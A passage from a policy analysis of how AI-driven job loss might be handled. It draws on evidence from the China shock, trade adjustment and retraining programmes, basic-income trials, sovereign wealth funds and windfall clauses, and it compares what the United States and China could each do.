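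China's government is sensitive about youth unemployment. In the summer of 2023, after the official rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 per cent, it stopped publishing the figure for several months, then resumed with a method that excluded students. It is nevertheless pressing for AI in nearly every industry by 2030. It can suppress protest more easily than an American government can, but angry workers have no elections through which to replace it peacefully.

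The claim that economic trouble makes a state reckless abroad has weaker support. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during a recession and mass protests, and many people concluded that it wanted a distraction. But the political scientist Taylor Fravel found in a 2005 study that China's leaders had more often compromised in territorial disputes when they faced unrest at home, because they wanted their neighbours' cooperation. Past job losses have changed how people vote, but that is a much smaller effect than starting a war. A more likely danger is that a government short of money and public support would be unable to keep an unpopular agreement on AI, or to convince its rival that the next government would keep it.

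### Whether fear of falling behind prevents action

The rivalry could also make the economic problem worse. Anthropic warns that governments in a close race may avoid policies for responsible AI for fear of falling behind, but again gives no example. The same fear could discourage them from taxing AI or slowing its adoption.

In the baseline scenario of Korinek and Suh's model, a government that wanted to maximise wage growth would start holding back automation after about 14 years. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything it could have produced. A country that did this alone would fall far behind a rival that did not, so each government has a reason to wait for the other to act first.

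Lobbyists already use this argument. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) accepts that governments may need new revenue for welfare and retraining, but opposes taxes on compute or AI use, arguing that they would slow companies' adoption of a technology that national competitiveness depends on. This isn't evidence that any government has dropped a tax for that reason. President Trump's order against state AI laws is the closest example, since it cited the race with adversaries, but it concerned regulation rather than taxes. Canada did abandon a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, but because Trump had broken off trade talks over it, not because it feared a foreign lead in AI.

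There is also some evidence against the claim. In December 2025 Beijing's city labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker after automating the job with AI. Rulings like this make it more expensive to replace workers, yet China has issued them while competing hard with the United States.

How much a tax on AI weakens a country in the competition depends on how the tax is designed. A tax on compute raises costs for every company that trains or uses AI, and Korinek and Lockwood advise against it while people are still the main consumers. They prefer to tax AI services only when households buy them, through ordinary sales or value-added taxes. A factory or laboratory that used AI would pay nothing extra, and exporters could reclaim the tax as they do now. The risk of falling behind is therefore a much better argument against taxing compute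 than against taxing what households buy.

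## How earlier programmes coped with mass job loss

Economists have traced what happened to many of the workers in earlier mass job losses. The best-studied case is the China shock, the loss of American factory jobs as Chinese exports surged after 2000. The US government already had a programme for workers displaced by trade, but it reached only a small share of them. In the same years, China laid off tens of millions of its own state employees.

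### The China shock

Economists used to expect that displaced factory workers would move to other industries or other regions, which would spread the losses thinly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this by comparing American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. A zone's exposure to Chinese imports depends on what its factories made at the start:

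exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs) × (growth of Chinese imports as a share of the American market).

If furniture makers employ a fifth of a zone's workers, and Chinese imports take a further 10 per cent of the furniture market over a decade, the zone's exposure is 2 percentage points. Imports can also rise because American demand changes, which would confuse cause and effect, so the economists used only the import growth they could predict from China's exports of the same goods to other rich countries. On their conservative estimate, Chinese competition accounted for a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

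Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed 722 zones and found that the damage persisted in 2019, nine years after the growth in imports had levelled off. For each point of exposure, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by 1.79 points, so the furniture zone would lose about 3.6 points. Average exposure was 0.89 points, which implies a fall of 1.59 points, or 59 per cent of the actual decline. Averaging this with a second data source gives 55 per cent. About 86 per cent of the loss showed up as lower overall employment, because other local industries took on few extra workers and few people moved away. Government transfers replaced little of the lost income. Most of the increase in transfers came through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after they retire or become too disabled to work.

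Well-educated places coped better. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed zones in the United States. In 2000, 43 per cent of working-age people in North Hickory had manufacturing jobs and 16 per cent had degrees, compared with 17 and 34 per cent in Raleigh-Cary. Nationally, employment rates eventually recovered in zones with many graduates, largely because people left, but stayed down in zones with few. An earlier surge of Japanese exports, which hit richer and better-educated areas, had no detectable effect on their employment rates.

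A critique published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) stresses that these studies measure how exposed places fared relative to others. They do not establish how many jobs the whole country lost, since cheaper imports could have created work elsewhere. In *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) estimated a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is less than 2 per cent of American employment, a small shock compared with those in the AI scenarios.

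A newer paper, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), uses records that track individual workers from job to job to separate the effects on places from the effects on people. By 2019, a zone with one standard deviation more exposure than another had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 per cent of its original working-age population but gained other jobs equal to 3.5 per cent. Its employment rate still fell, because its population grew faster than its number of jobs. In a town with 1,000 people of working age and 700 jobs, these estimates amount to about 21 extra jobs and 50 extra people, which lowers the employment rate from 70 to 68.7 per cent.

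The new jobs went mostly to young adults and immigrants, often in low-paying services such as shops, restaurants and care. The original factory workers became less likely to work in another zone or to get a well-paid job. Much of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young men without degrees who never took factory jobs, so layoff figures would not include them.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

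President Kennedy created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. In its later form, it could pay for two years or more of training, and it extended workers' unemployment benefits while they studied. A group of workers first had to petition the government and show that foreign competition had caused their layoffs.

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether TAA helped the people it reached. One is the government's official evaluation, which D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, summarise. The other is by Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

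| | Official evaluation | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Participants and similar unemployed people who were ineligible | Workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict investigators |
| Workers | People in 25 states who mostly lost jobs in 2005 or 2006 | About 300,000 people over 20 years |
| Period followed | 4 years | 10 years |
| Earnings | In year 4, between $3,300 lower and no different | About $50,000 higher in total, but no annual gain by year 10 |

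Hyman's method relies on petitions being assigned almost at random to investigators, some of whom approved far more than others. Suppose strict investigators approve 60 per cent of similar petitions and lenient ones 80 per cent, and workers whose cases go to the lenient ones later earn $4,000 more on average. The choice of investigator changes the outcome for only 20 per cent of workers, so approval must be worth an average of $4,000/0.2, or $20,000, to each of them. This avoids a weakness of the official evaluation, which matched people on age, education, past earnings and much else but could not match them on motivation or other unrecorded traits.

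Timing explains part of the disagreement. Participants in the official evaluation spent long periods in training, and about half of the trainees finished after the 2007–2009 recession had begun, while many in the comparison group had found work before it. Four years may also have been too short to observe the full benefit. Half of the participants received income support without TAA-funded training, and they did worse than the trainees.

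Hyman's study is the better guide to whether the programme could help, but it found only modest benefits. Workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, and their later advantage faded, perhaps because short vocational courses taught skills that went out of date. Hyman estimates a return on the programme's costs of between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year, and considers this a lower bound. The method measures the effect on borderline cases, where investigators might disagree, so the effect on clear-cut cases could differ.

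The larger failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was that it reached so few people. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved none of the 26 petitions they received in the programme's first six years. Approval rates rose to 81 per cent in 1980, then fell below 15 per cent after President Reagan took office. Between 2004 and 2006, with the China shock well under way, TAA covered an average of 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

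One small part of TAA, wage insurance, did well. It paid workers aged 50 or over up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years and earnings by $18,000 over four years. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. Its effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year, because it had mainly helped people find work sooner. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), an earlier study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues,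 suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

### Short-time work, Danish retraining and training for particular industries

Germany tries to prevent layoffs through a short-time work scheme called *Kurzarbeit*. An employer cuts hours and the state pays 60 per cent of the lost take-home pay, or 67 per cent for parents. A childless worker who normally takes home €2,000 a month and goes to half-time would get about €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the state. About 1.5 million people were on the scheme at its peak in 2009. Germany's output fell by more than 5 per cent that year, but its unemployment rate hardly rose.

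The scheme was only part of the reason Germany lost fewer jobs than expected. The economists Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt (2011) attributed about 40 per cent of the difference to firms having hired too few people in the preceding boom. Accounts that let workers bank overtime and use it up later also helped.

The effects of Italy's short-time work scheme are easier to isolate because eligibility depended on a firm's size and industry. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023) found that the scheme greatly reduced hours and kept many more people employed. But less productive firms were more likely to use it, and in a persistent downturn it kept workers from moving to more productive ones. Short-time work therefore suits a temporary fall in demand much better than a lasting change in technology.

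Denmark makes it easy to dismiss workers, then supports them generously while they look for work. Its unemployment insurance replaces up to 90 per cent of previous pay, though most people get less because of a cap, and recipients must take part in job-search programmes or training. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues (2023) used the same method across seven European countries to compare how much income people lost after losing their jobs. Workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least, while those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much. Spending on programmes to get people back to work predicted a good part of the difference, although these countries differ in many other ways.

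Experimental evidence from Denmark indicates that both pressure and training help unemployed people find jobs. In a trial that began in 2005, officials used birth dates to assign newly unemployed people either to the normal system or to early courses and frequent meetings. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours (2008) found that the typical spell of unemployment fell from 14 weeks to 11.5. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen (2023) used the near-random assignment of people to caseworkers, much as Hyman used assignment to investigators, and found that classroom training raised employment by 25 per cent two years after a job loss. The gains were larger for people whose occupations were exposed to offshoring.

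Job training in the United States has a mixed record. In a national experiment covering 28 areas and more than 30,000 people, access to federally funded training had not raised earnings after 30 months. The best results come from programmes that train people for particular industries, such as health care or information technology, in cooperation with employers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed four randomised trials of such programmes and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training, mainly because participants got better-paid jobs.

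These programmes choose their students carefully. In WorkAdvance, one of the trials, only about one applicant in five was eligible and passed the screening. Most participants had low incomes, and many were young, so the trials are weak evidence of how a 50-year-old accountant would do. The programmes were also small enough that their graduates did not flood the occupations they entered.

### China's layoffs from state enterprises

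In the late 1990s China closed, sold or shrank thousands of loss-making state enterprises. According to official figures, state enterprises laid off 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003, more than ten times the American job losses from Chinese imports. Many of these workers had also relied on their employer for housing, health care and a pension.

The Chinese government set up three layers of support. A laid-off worker could spend up to three years attached to a re-employment centre, which paid a living allowance and social insurance contributions and offered training. Those still out of work could then claim unemployment insurance for up to two years. The third layer was *dibao*, a minimum-income scheme that topped up the income of poor urban households to a locally set line. The number of urban recipients grew from under 3 million in 1999 to more than 20 million in 2002.

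China's government reported that about two thirds of workers laid off by 2001 had found new jobs. Independent evidence is less favourable. John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai (2006) surveyed five large cities and found that unemployment had reached double figures in all of them, while the official national rate was about 4 per cent. Most people who lost jobs relied on relatives, because public support had limited coverage. In a survey of the country's 35 largest cities in 2003–04, Shaohua Chen, Martin Ravallion and Youjuan Wang found that nearly three quarters of people with incomes below the *dibao* line received nothing from the scheme.

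Many workers protested over unpaid wages, pensions and severance. In spring 2002 tens of thousands demonstrated in the north-eastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing. The authorities met some of their demands and imprisoned two of the Liaoyang leaders for subversion. Official counts of "mass incidents" rose from about 10,000 in 1994 to 74,000 in 2004, though these also include disputes over land and other grievances.

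The protests stayed local and never threatened the party's hold on power. The effect of the support is hard to separate from the effects of repression and rapid growth. The political scientist Jennifer Pan argues in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that local officials also used *dibao* to monitor people they considered a threat to order, and that this caused resentment. The economy was growing by around 8 per cent a year, and private firms were hiring. The layoffs are therefore good evidence that the party can survive mass unemployment when other kinds of work are growing rapidly, but weak evidence about a shock that reduces demand for labour everywhere.

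### How economic shocks change votes

David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) applied the China-shock method to American elections between 2000 and 2016 and found "strong though not definitive" evidence of political polarisation. Areas exposed to Chinese import competition became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress if they had white majorities, and more likely to elect liberal Democrats if white people were a minority. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved towards the Republicans.

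Other researchers disagree about which party gained or why. Yi Che and colleagues found that counties exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Democrats in congressional elections during the 2000s, when Democrats were more sceptical of trade, but that this advantage later disappeared. Diana Mutz (2018) interviewed the same voters in 2012 and 2016 and found that changes in their personal finances did not explain who switched to Donald Trump. She thought a perceived threat to their group's status mattered more. Stephen Morgan reanalysed the same data and concluded that economic interests could not be separated from status so easily. The evidence that job losses changed American politics is fairly strong, but which party gained seems to have depended on what the parties offered at the time.

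Help for workers may have softened the political reaction. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which found that losing jobs to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more than other job losses did, especially where officials had rejected more workers' applications for TAA. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties where officials approved a larger share of TAA applications. But voters can also reward a policy that brings them no jobs. Autor and his co-authors found in 2024 that Trump's 2018–19 tariffs had not raised employment in the industries they protected, yet support for Republicans rose in the areas where those industries were concentrated.

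In the early 1930s, German Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes during the Depression. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, studied four elections between 1930 and 1933 in about a thousand districts. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was 2 to 5 percentage points higher. The pattern also held between neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border. Austerity probably added to the party's support, but it does not by itself explain the 37 per cent of the vote the Nazis won in July 1932.

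Gary King and colleagues (2008) found that Germans who had lost their jobs in the Depression, or were likely to, turned mostly to the Communists. The Nazis gained most among people who were hurt by the Depression but at little risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. A government worried about the political effects of AI would therefore have to consider people who keep their jobs but lose income or public services, as well as people who are laid off.

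### When there are few other jobs

Nearly all these programmes depend on other jobs existing. Wage insurance pays nothing until a worker finds a new job, and short-time work makes sense only if normal hours will return. Hyman found that in the hardest-hit areas, TAA made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another commuting zone. If AI could do nearly all paid mental work, moving to an office job in another industry or city would not protect workers.

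Retraining could still help before human-level AI arrives, and afterwards as long as people keep most physical work. But if millions of office workers trained as nurses and electricians at once, they would compete with one another and with the people already in those jobs. A trial that placed a few hundred graduates cannot measure that effect.

The findings about coverage apply much better to AI, because a programme can get money to people who have lost their jobs whether or not there are other jobs to find. TAA made workers prove that imports caused their job loss, and proving that AI did would often be harder. Leibenluft therefore recommends making most help available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. The number of workers would also be much larger. RAND's simulation of AI displacing 10 per cent of the workforce implies about 17 million Americans, and TAA would take about 130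 years to cover them all at its 2004–06 pace.

The China shock's effect on young people may already be recurring, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is falling in occupations exposed to AI. Programmes for displaced workers would miss people who never got a first job, because they have no lost job to report, and unemployment insurance usually requires a record of past work.

Geography may matter less when office jobs disappear than it did when factory towns lost work. Office work is spread across many cities, often the well-educated ones that recovered best from Chinese import competition. Those cities adapted partly because people could move elsewhere for work, but moving would help little if the same jobs were disappearing everywhere.

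The political findings do not depend on whether displaced workers can find new jobs, and permanent losses might provoke a stronger reaction than temporary ones. The German evidence on austerity is especially relevant to the United States, where a falling labour share would reduce federal revenue just as more people needed help. Lost income tax would be less of a problem for China, but it could no longer count on private-sector hiring, which made the layoffs of the 1990s bearable.

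## Cash payments, public funds and ownership as replacements for wages

If AI did nearly all paid mental work, many people would need income that did not depend on a job. Governments could tax the new wealth and pay everyone a regular sum, or the public could own part of the companies that earned it. Researchers have tested regular payments in several places, and some governments have run public funds for decades.

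### Trials of unconditional cash

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the result. It supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments through the research group OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

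Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and the share in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so $12,000 a year left it roughly $8,600 better off. People used the extra time mostly for leisure. They did not find better jobs or start more businesses. Their well-being improved in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group.

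In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial, which Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) describe in *Universal Basic Income*. (Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.) They divided 295 villages at random into four groups:

| Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| 80 | The same amount for 2 years |
| 71 | About $500 at the start |
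| 100 | Nothing |

The published results come from surveys that ended in January 2020, when adults in the first three groups had received about the same total. Businesses in villages with 12-year payments earned over 50 per cent more, after costs, than those in villages without payments. People worked as much as before, but many moved from paid farm work to working for themselves. The single payment helped businesses about as much. The two-year payments helped less, perhaps because people could neither invest a large sum at once nor count on the money continuing.

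Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend has usually exceeded $1,000 since 1996. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on employment, though the share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think recipients' spending created enough jobs to offset any reduction in the desire to work. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2022) finds evidence of both effects.

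None of these cases tests an economy without work. The payments supplemented other income, and recipients could still look for jobs. The money also came from outside the local economy, from donors or from oil and investments. A government that paid everyone would have to raise the money at home, and the payments might push up rents.

The studies also focus on whether cash makes people work less, which would hardly matter if employers no longer needed them. Their well-being without a job would matter more. The American gain in well-being lasted only a year. Depression fell in the Kenyan villages, but most people there were still working.

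### What $1,000 a month would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.12 trillion a year. That is almost 10 per cent of a GDP of about $32 trillion, and nearly three fifths of what the federal government now collects. Taxing the payment back from people with high incomes would lower the net cost. If the government recovered the full amount from half of all adults, the net cost would fall to about $1.6 trillion.

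The $12,000 payment would replace only about a sixth of today's wages. Workers receive about 57 per cent of GDP, or $70,000 for each adult. The payment is also below the federal poverty line for a person living alone, about $16,000.

AI companies could not pay for these payments today. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, enough to fund the payments for eight days. The company also made an operating loss that quarter.

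A much richer economy could easily afford the payments. Suppose AI doubled output to $64 trillion while workers' share fell to 20 per cent. Other income would then be about $51 trillion. An extra 6 per cent tax on that income would pay every adult $1,000 a month, and a 36 per cent tax would pay every adult $70,000 a year. The difficulty would be political, because the government would have to collect the money from very powerful owners.

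### How Norway and Alaska protected their funds

A public wealth fund avoids part of this difficulty by making the public an owner. The state buys shares, bonds and property, and spends some of the returns. Norway's fund, which holds the government's income from oil and gas, is worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

Norway's fund invests only abroad, so politicians cannot use it to support favoured companies at home. A guideline limits average withdrawals to the expected return after inflation, which the government currently puts at 3 per cent a year. If the fund earns that much, withdrawals at that rate do not reduce its real value. The government spends the money through its ordinary budget instead of paying it directly to citizens.

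Alaska created its fund after legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million. The state's constitution requires it to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties and forbids it to spend the principal. The dividend has much weaker protection. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half its funding. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, ruling that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature, regardless of the formula in the law. A fund meant to replace wages would need to protect the payments as well as the principal.

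Both governments owned oil fields before companies pumped the oil, so they could set terms early. They do not own AI companies, so they would have to tax the companies, buy shares in them or accept shares as a gift. An AI fund would also be less diversified than Norway's, which holds shares in thousands of companies. Futurism objects that such a fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The objection is sound for a fund that people rely on every year. But AI shares have an advantage as insurance, because they would probably be worth most if AI replaced most workers.

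### Whether governments would still need their citizens

Several oil-rich monarchies pay for generous public services while collecting little or no income tax. Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that a government that needs little tax from its people has less reason to give them a say. It can also use oil money to buy support or fund its security forces.

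Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could have the same effect everywhere. Governments and companies invest in people's education and health partly because they need those people's work and taxes. If AI supplied the work and the revenue, they would lose that motive. A cash payment would not restore it, since people who depend on a payment have little to bargain with if the government cuts it. Drago and Laine therefore want to spread AI tools that keep individuals economically useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions before AI replaces people's work.

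An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo supports the link between tax and political participation. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a city whose government sent property-tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work.

The evidence on oil itself is more disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries for up to two centuries and found that becoming dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. If they are right, public ownership of AI could increase the danger that Drago and Laine describe, because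 it would give the government a large income of its own.

Kevin Morrison (2009) found that non-tax revenue made both democracies and dictatorships more stable. That fits Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its people heavily. The finding suggests that AI revenue would be more likely to entrench China's present system than to overturn America's. But governments funded by oil still need soldiers, police and civil servants. A government that could replace them with AI would depend on its citizens less than any oil monarchy does, so the record of the oil states may understate the risk from AI.

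### How sharing a windfall could make a race safer

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits. The promise costs little when it is made, because such profits are unlikely for any one company. For example, a clause might require a company to give away a fifth of any yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, and a company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would give away $240 billion.

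*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the Armstrong model, in which competitors cut precautions because they fear losing. The clause requires the winner to give much of the prize to causes that every competitor values, which makes losing less bad. The second team then has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader, and the leader can be more cautious.

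Take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, so that a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to a competitor as its own. Suppose that both competitors value money given to the shared causes at 80 per cent of money they keep. If the winner gives away half the prize, winning safely is worth 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9, and losing safely is worth 0.25 + 0.4, or 0.65. The gap has shrunk from 50 per cent of the winner's value to 28 per cent, which is the new effective enmity. The leader's safety rises from 0.2/0.5 to 0.2/0.28. The formulas give these results:

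| Share of prize pledged | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Expected value to leader | Expected value to second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 1.00 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader gains by giving away most of the prize, because without the clause it would probably cause a disaster and get nothing. It prefers the 65 per cent pledge, the smallest that lets it take full precautions. Bova and colleagues find that competitors generally have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. A leader already far enough ahead to take full precautions has no reason to sign, because the clause would only cost it money.

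The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. Bova and colleagues leave international agreements and competitors other than companies to later research. A clause between the United States and China would have to meet several further conditions.

Both governments would have to value what the shared money paid for. In the formula, the pledge would not change the leader's precautions if each government thought the donations were as bad as a disaster. A fund for vaccines or poor countries might satisfy both, but one controlled by the rival probably would not.

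The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize. Profits are easy to divide, but a share of them would not make a government that fears military domination feel safe. The clause could therefore reduce an economic rivalry much more than a contest for decisive strategic advantage.

The hardest condition to meet is that the winner keep its word. A company might become powerful enough to defy the courts, and no court could force a state with superintelligence to pay. The two countries could reduce this problem by sharing gains as they arose. Each might put shares in its leading AI companies into a fund held in a third country, long before anyone had won. A winner with a decisive advantage could still seize the fund. Each side would also need to check the other's AI income, which would be difficult if a state project kept its best system for its own use.

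### American proposals in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that making the American public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance had confirmed Trump's support for the idea. Trump's government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies.

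Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more radical plan that month. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year.

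That estimate assumes a payout of 5 per cent, or $350 billion, among about 340 million people. At Norway's 3 per cent, each person would get about $620. Even the larger amount would be about a twelfth of $1,000 a month. Paying every adult $1,000 a month at the 5 per cent rate would require a fund of about $62 trillion. The fund would also have to sell shares unless the companies, which spend heavily on data centres, paid large dividends. Sanders's office notes that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell, but people relying on the dividend would also lose income.

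Critics quoted by The Center Square warned that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. A tax on existing shares does not raise the cost of training a model, but investors might put less money into new companies if they feared that Congress would repeat the tax.

Public ownership could make it either harder or easier to pace AI development. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI shares by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion, which would give voters and officials a reason to oppose the rule. Sanders, however, intends a seven-member commission to use the public's shareholder votes to block harmful decisions and slow AI down. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, so the plan would also give the presidency more power.

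The companies' own proposals are milder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake for every citizen, among other ideas that it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomes the fund as a way to broaden ownership. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to American public funds. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan cites, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. If the funds paid out 5 per cent of that sum each year, each American would get about $6 a year.

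Anthropic would begin with expanded unemployment insurance. For unprecedented unemployment, it lists basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership, but says it is less certain about the right answers, according to a piece its CEO, Dario Amodei, published in June. He suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

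Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the public as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned 5 per cent of them would be more reluctant to let them fail.

### Countries with no frontier company

Most countries could lose wages to AI without gaining the profits. The Philippines, for example, earns nearly $40 billion a year from call centres and other outsourced office work. If foreign AI took over that work, the income would go to companies that the Philippine government has little power to tax. It could tax Filipinos' use of AI, but not use by the foreign customers who used to employ them. Canada dropped its digital tax under American pressure, which suggests that even rich American allies would have trouble taxing the companies directly.

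Countries with savings can buy shares in AI companies. Norway's fund already owns part of many large American technology companies. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British member of parliament Byrne (2026), calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns. Such a fund gives a country income even if it doesn't build a frontier model, but the fund has to buy before prices rise, and foreign governments could freeze its holdings in a dispute.

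Poor countries have little to invest, so they would depend on gifts or an international agreement. The amounts need not be large relative to a rich AI economy. At the Kenyan rate of $0.75 a day, the $240 billion from the windfall clause in the earlier example would pay about 880 million people for a year, which is more than the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty. No AI company is anywhere near the profits that would trigger such a payment, and neither the United States nor China has offered to share its gains on this scale.

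### What the United States and China could each do

The American government can send money quickly. In the spring of 2020 it made the first pandemic payments about two weeks after Congress approved them, and over the next year it sent more than $800 billion in three rounds. It can also tax the most valuable AI companies. But it has no federal wealth fund, it already borrows heavily, and a new Congress can cancel payments an earlier one approved.

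The Chinese state owns large parts of the economy and has used some of its shares to help pay for pensions. By the end of 2020 it had transferred 10 per cent of its holdings in 93 central enterprises and financial institutions, worth 1.68 trillion yuan, to social funds. It could do the same with shares in AI companies, though the country's leading ones are mostly private and many earn little.

Regular payments to households would be a larger change for Beijing. *Dibao* reaches only the poor, and Xi Jinping warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that encourages laziness. But in 2025 the government introduced a national childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. Spending 10 per cent of GDP on payments to about 1.1 billion adults would give each roughly 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month. This would take about three fifths of the government's general revenue, about the same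 share as payments of $1,000 a month would take in the United States.
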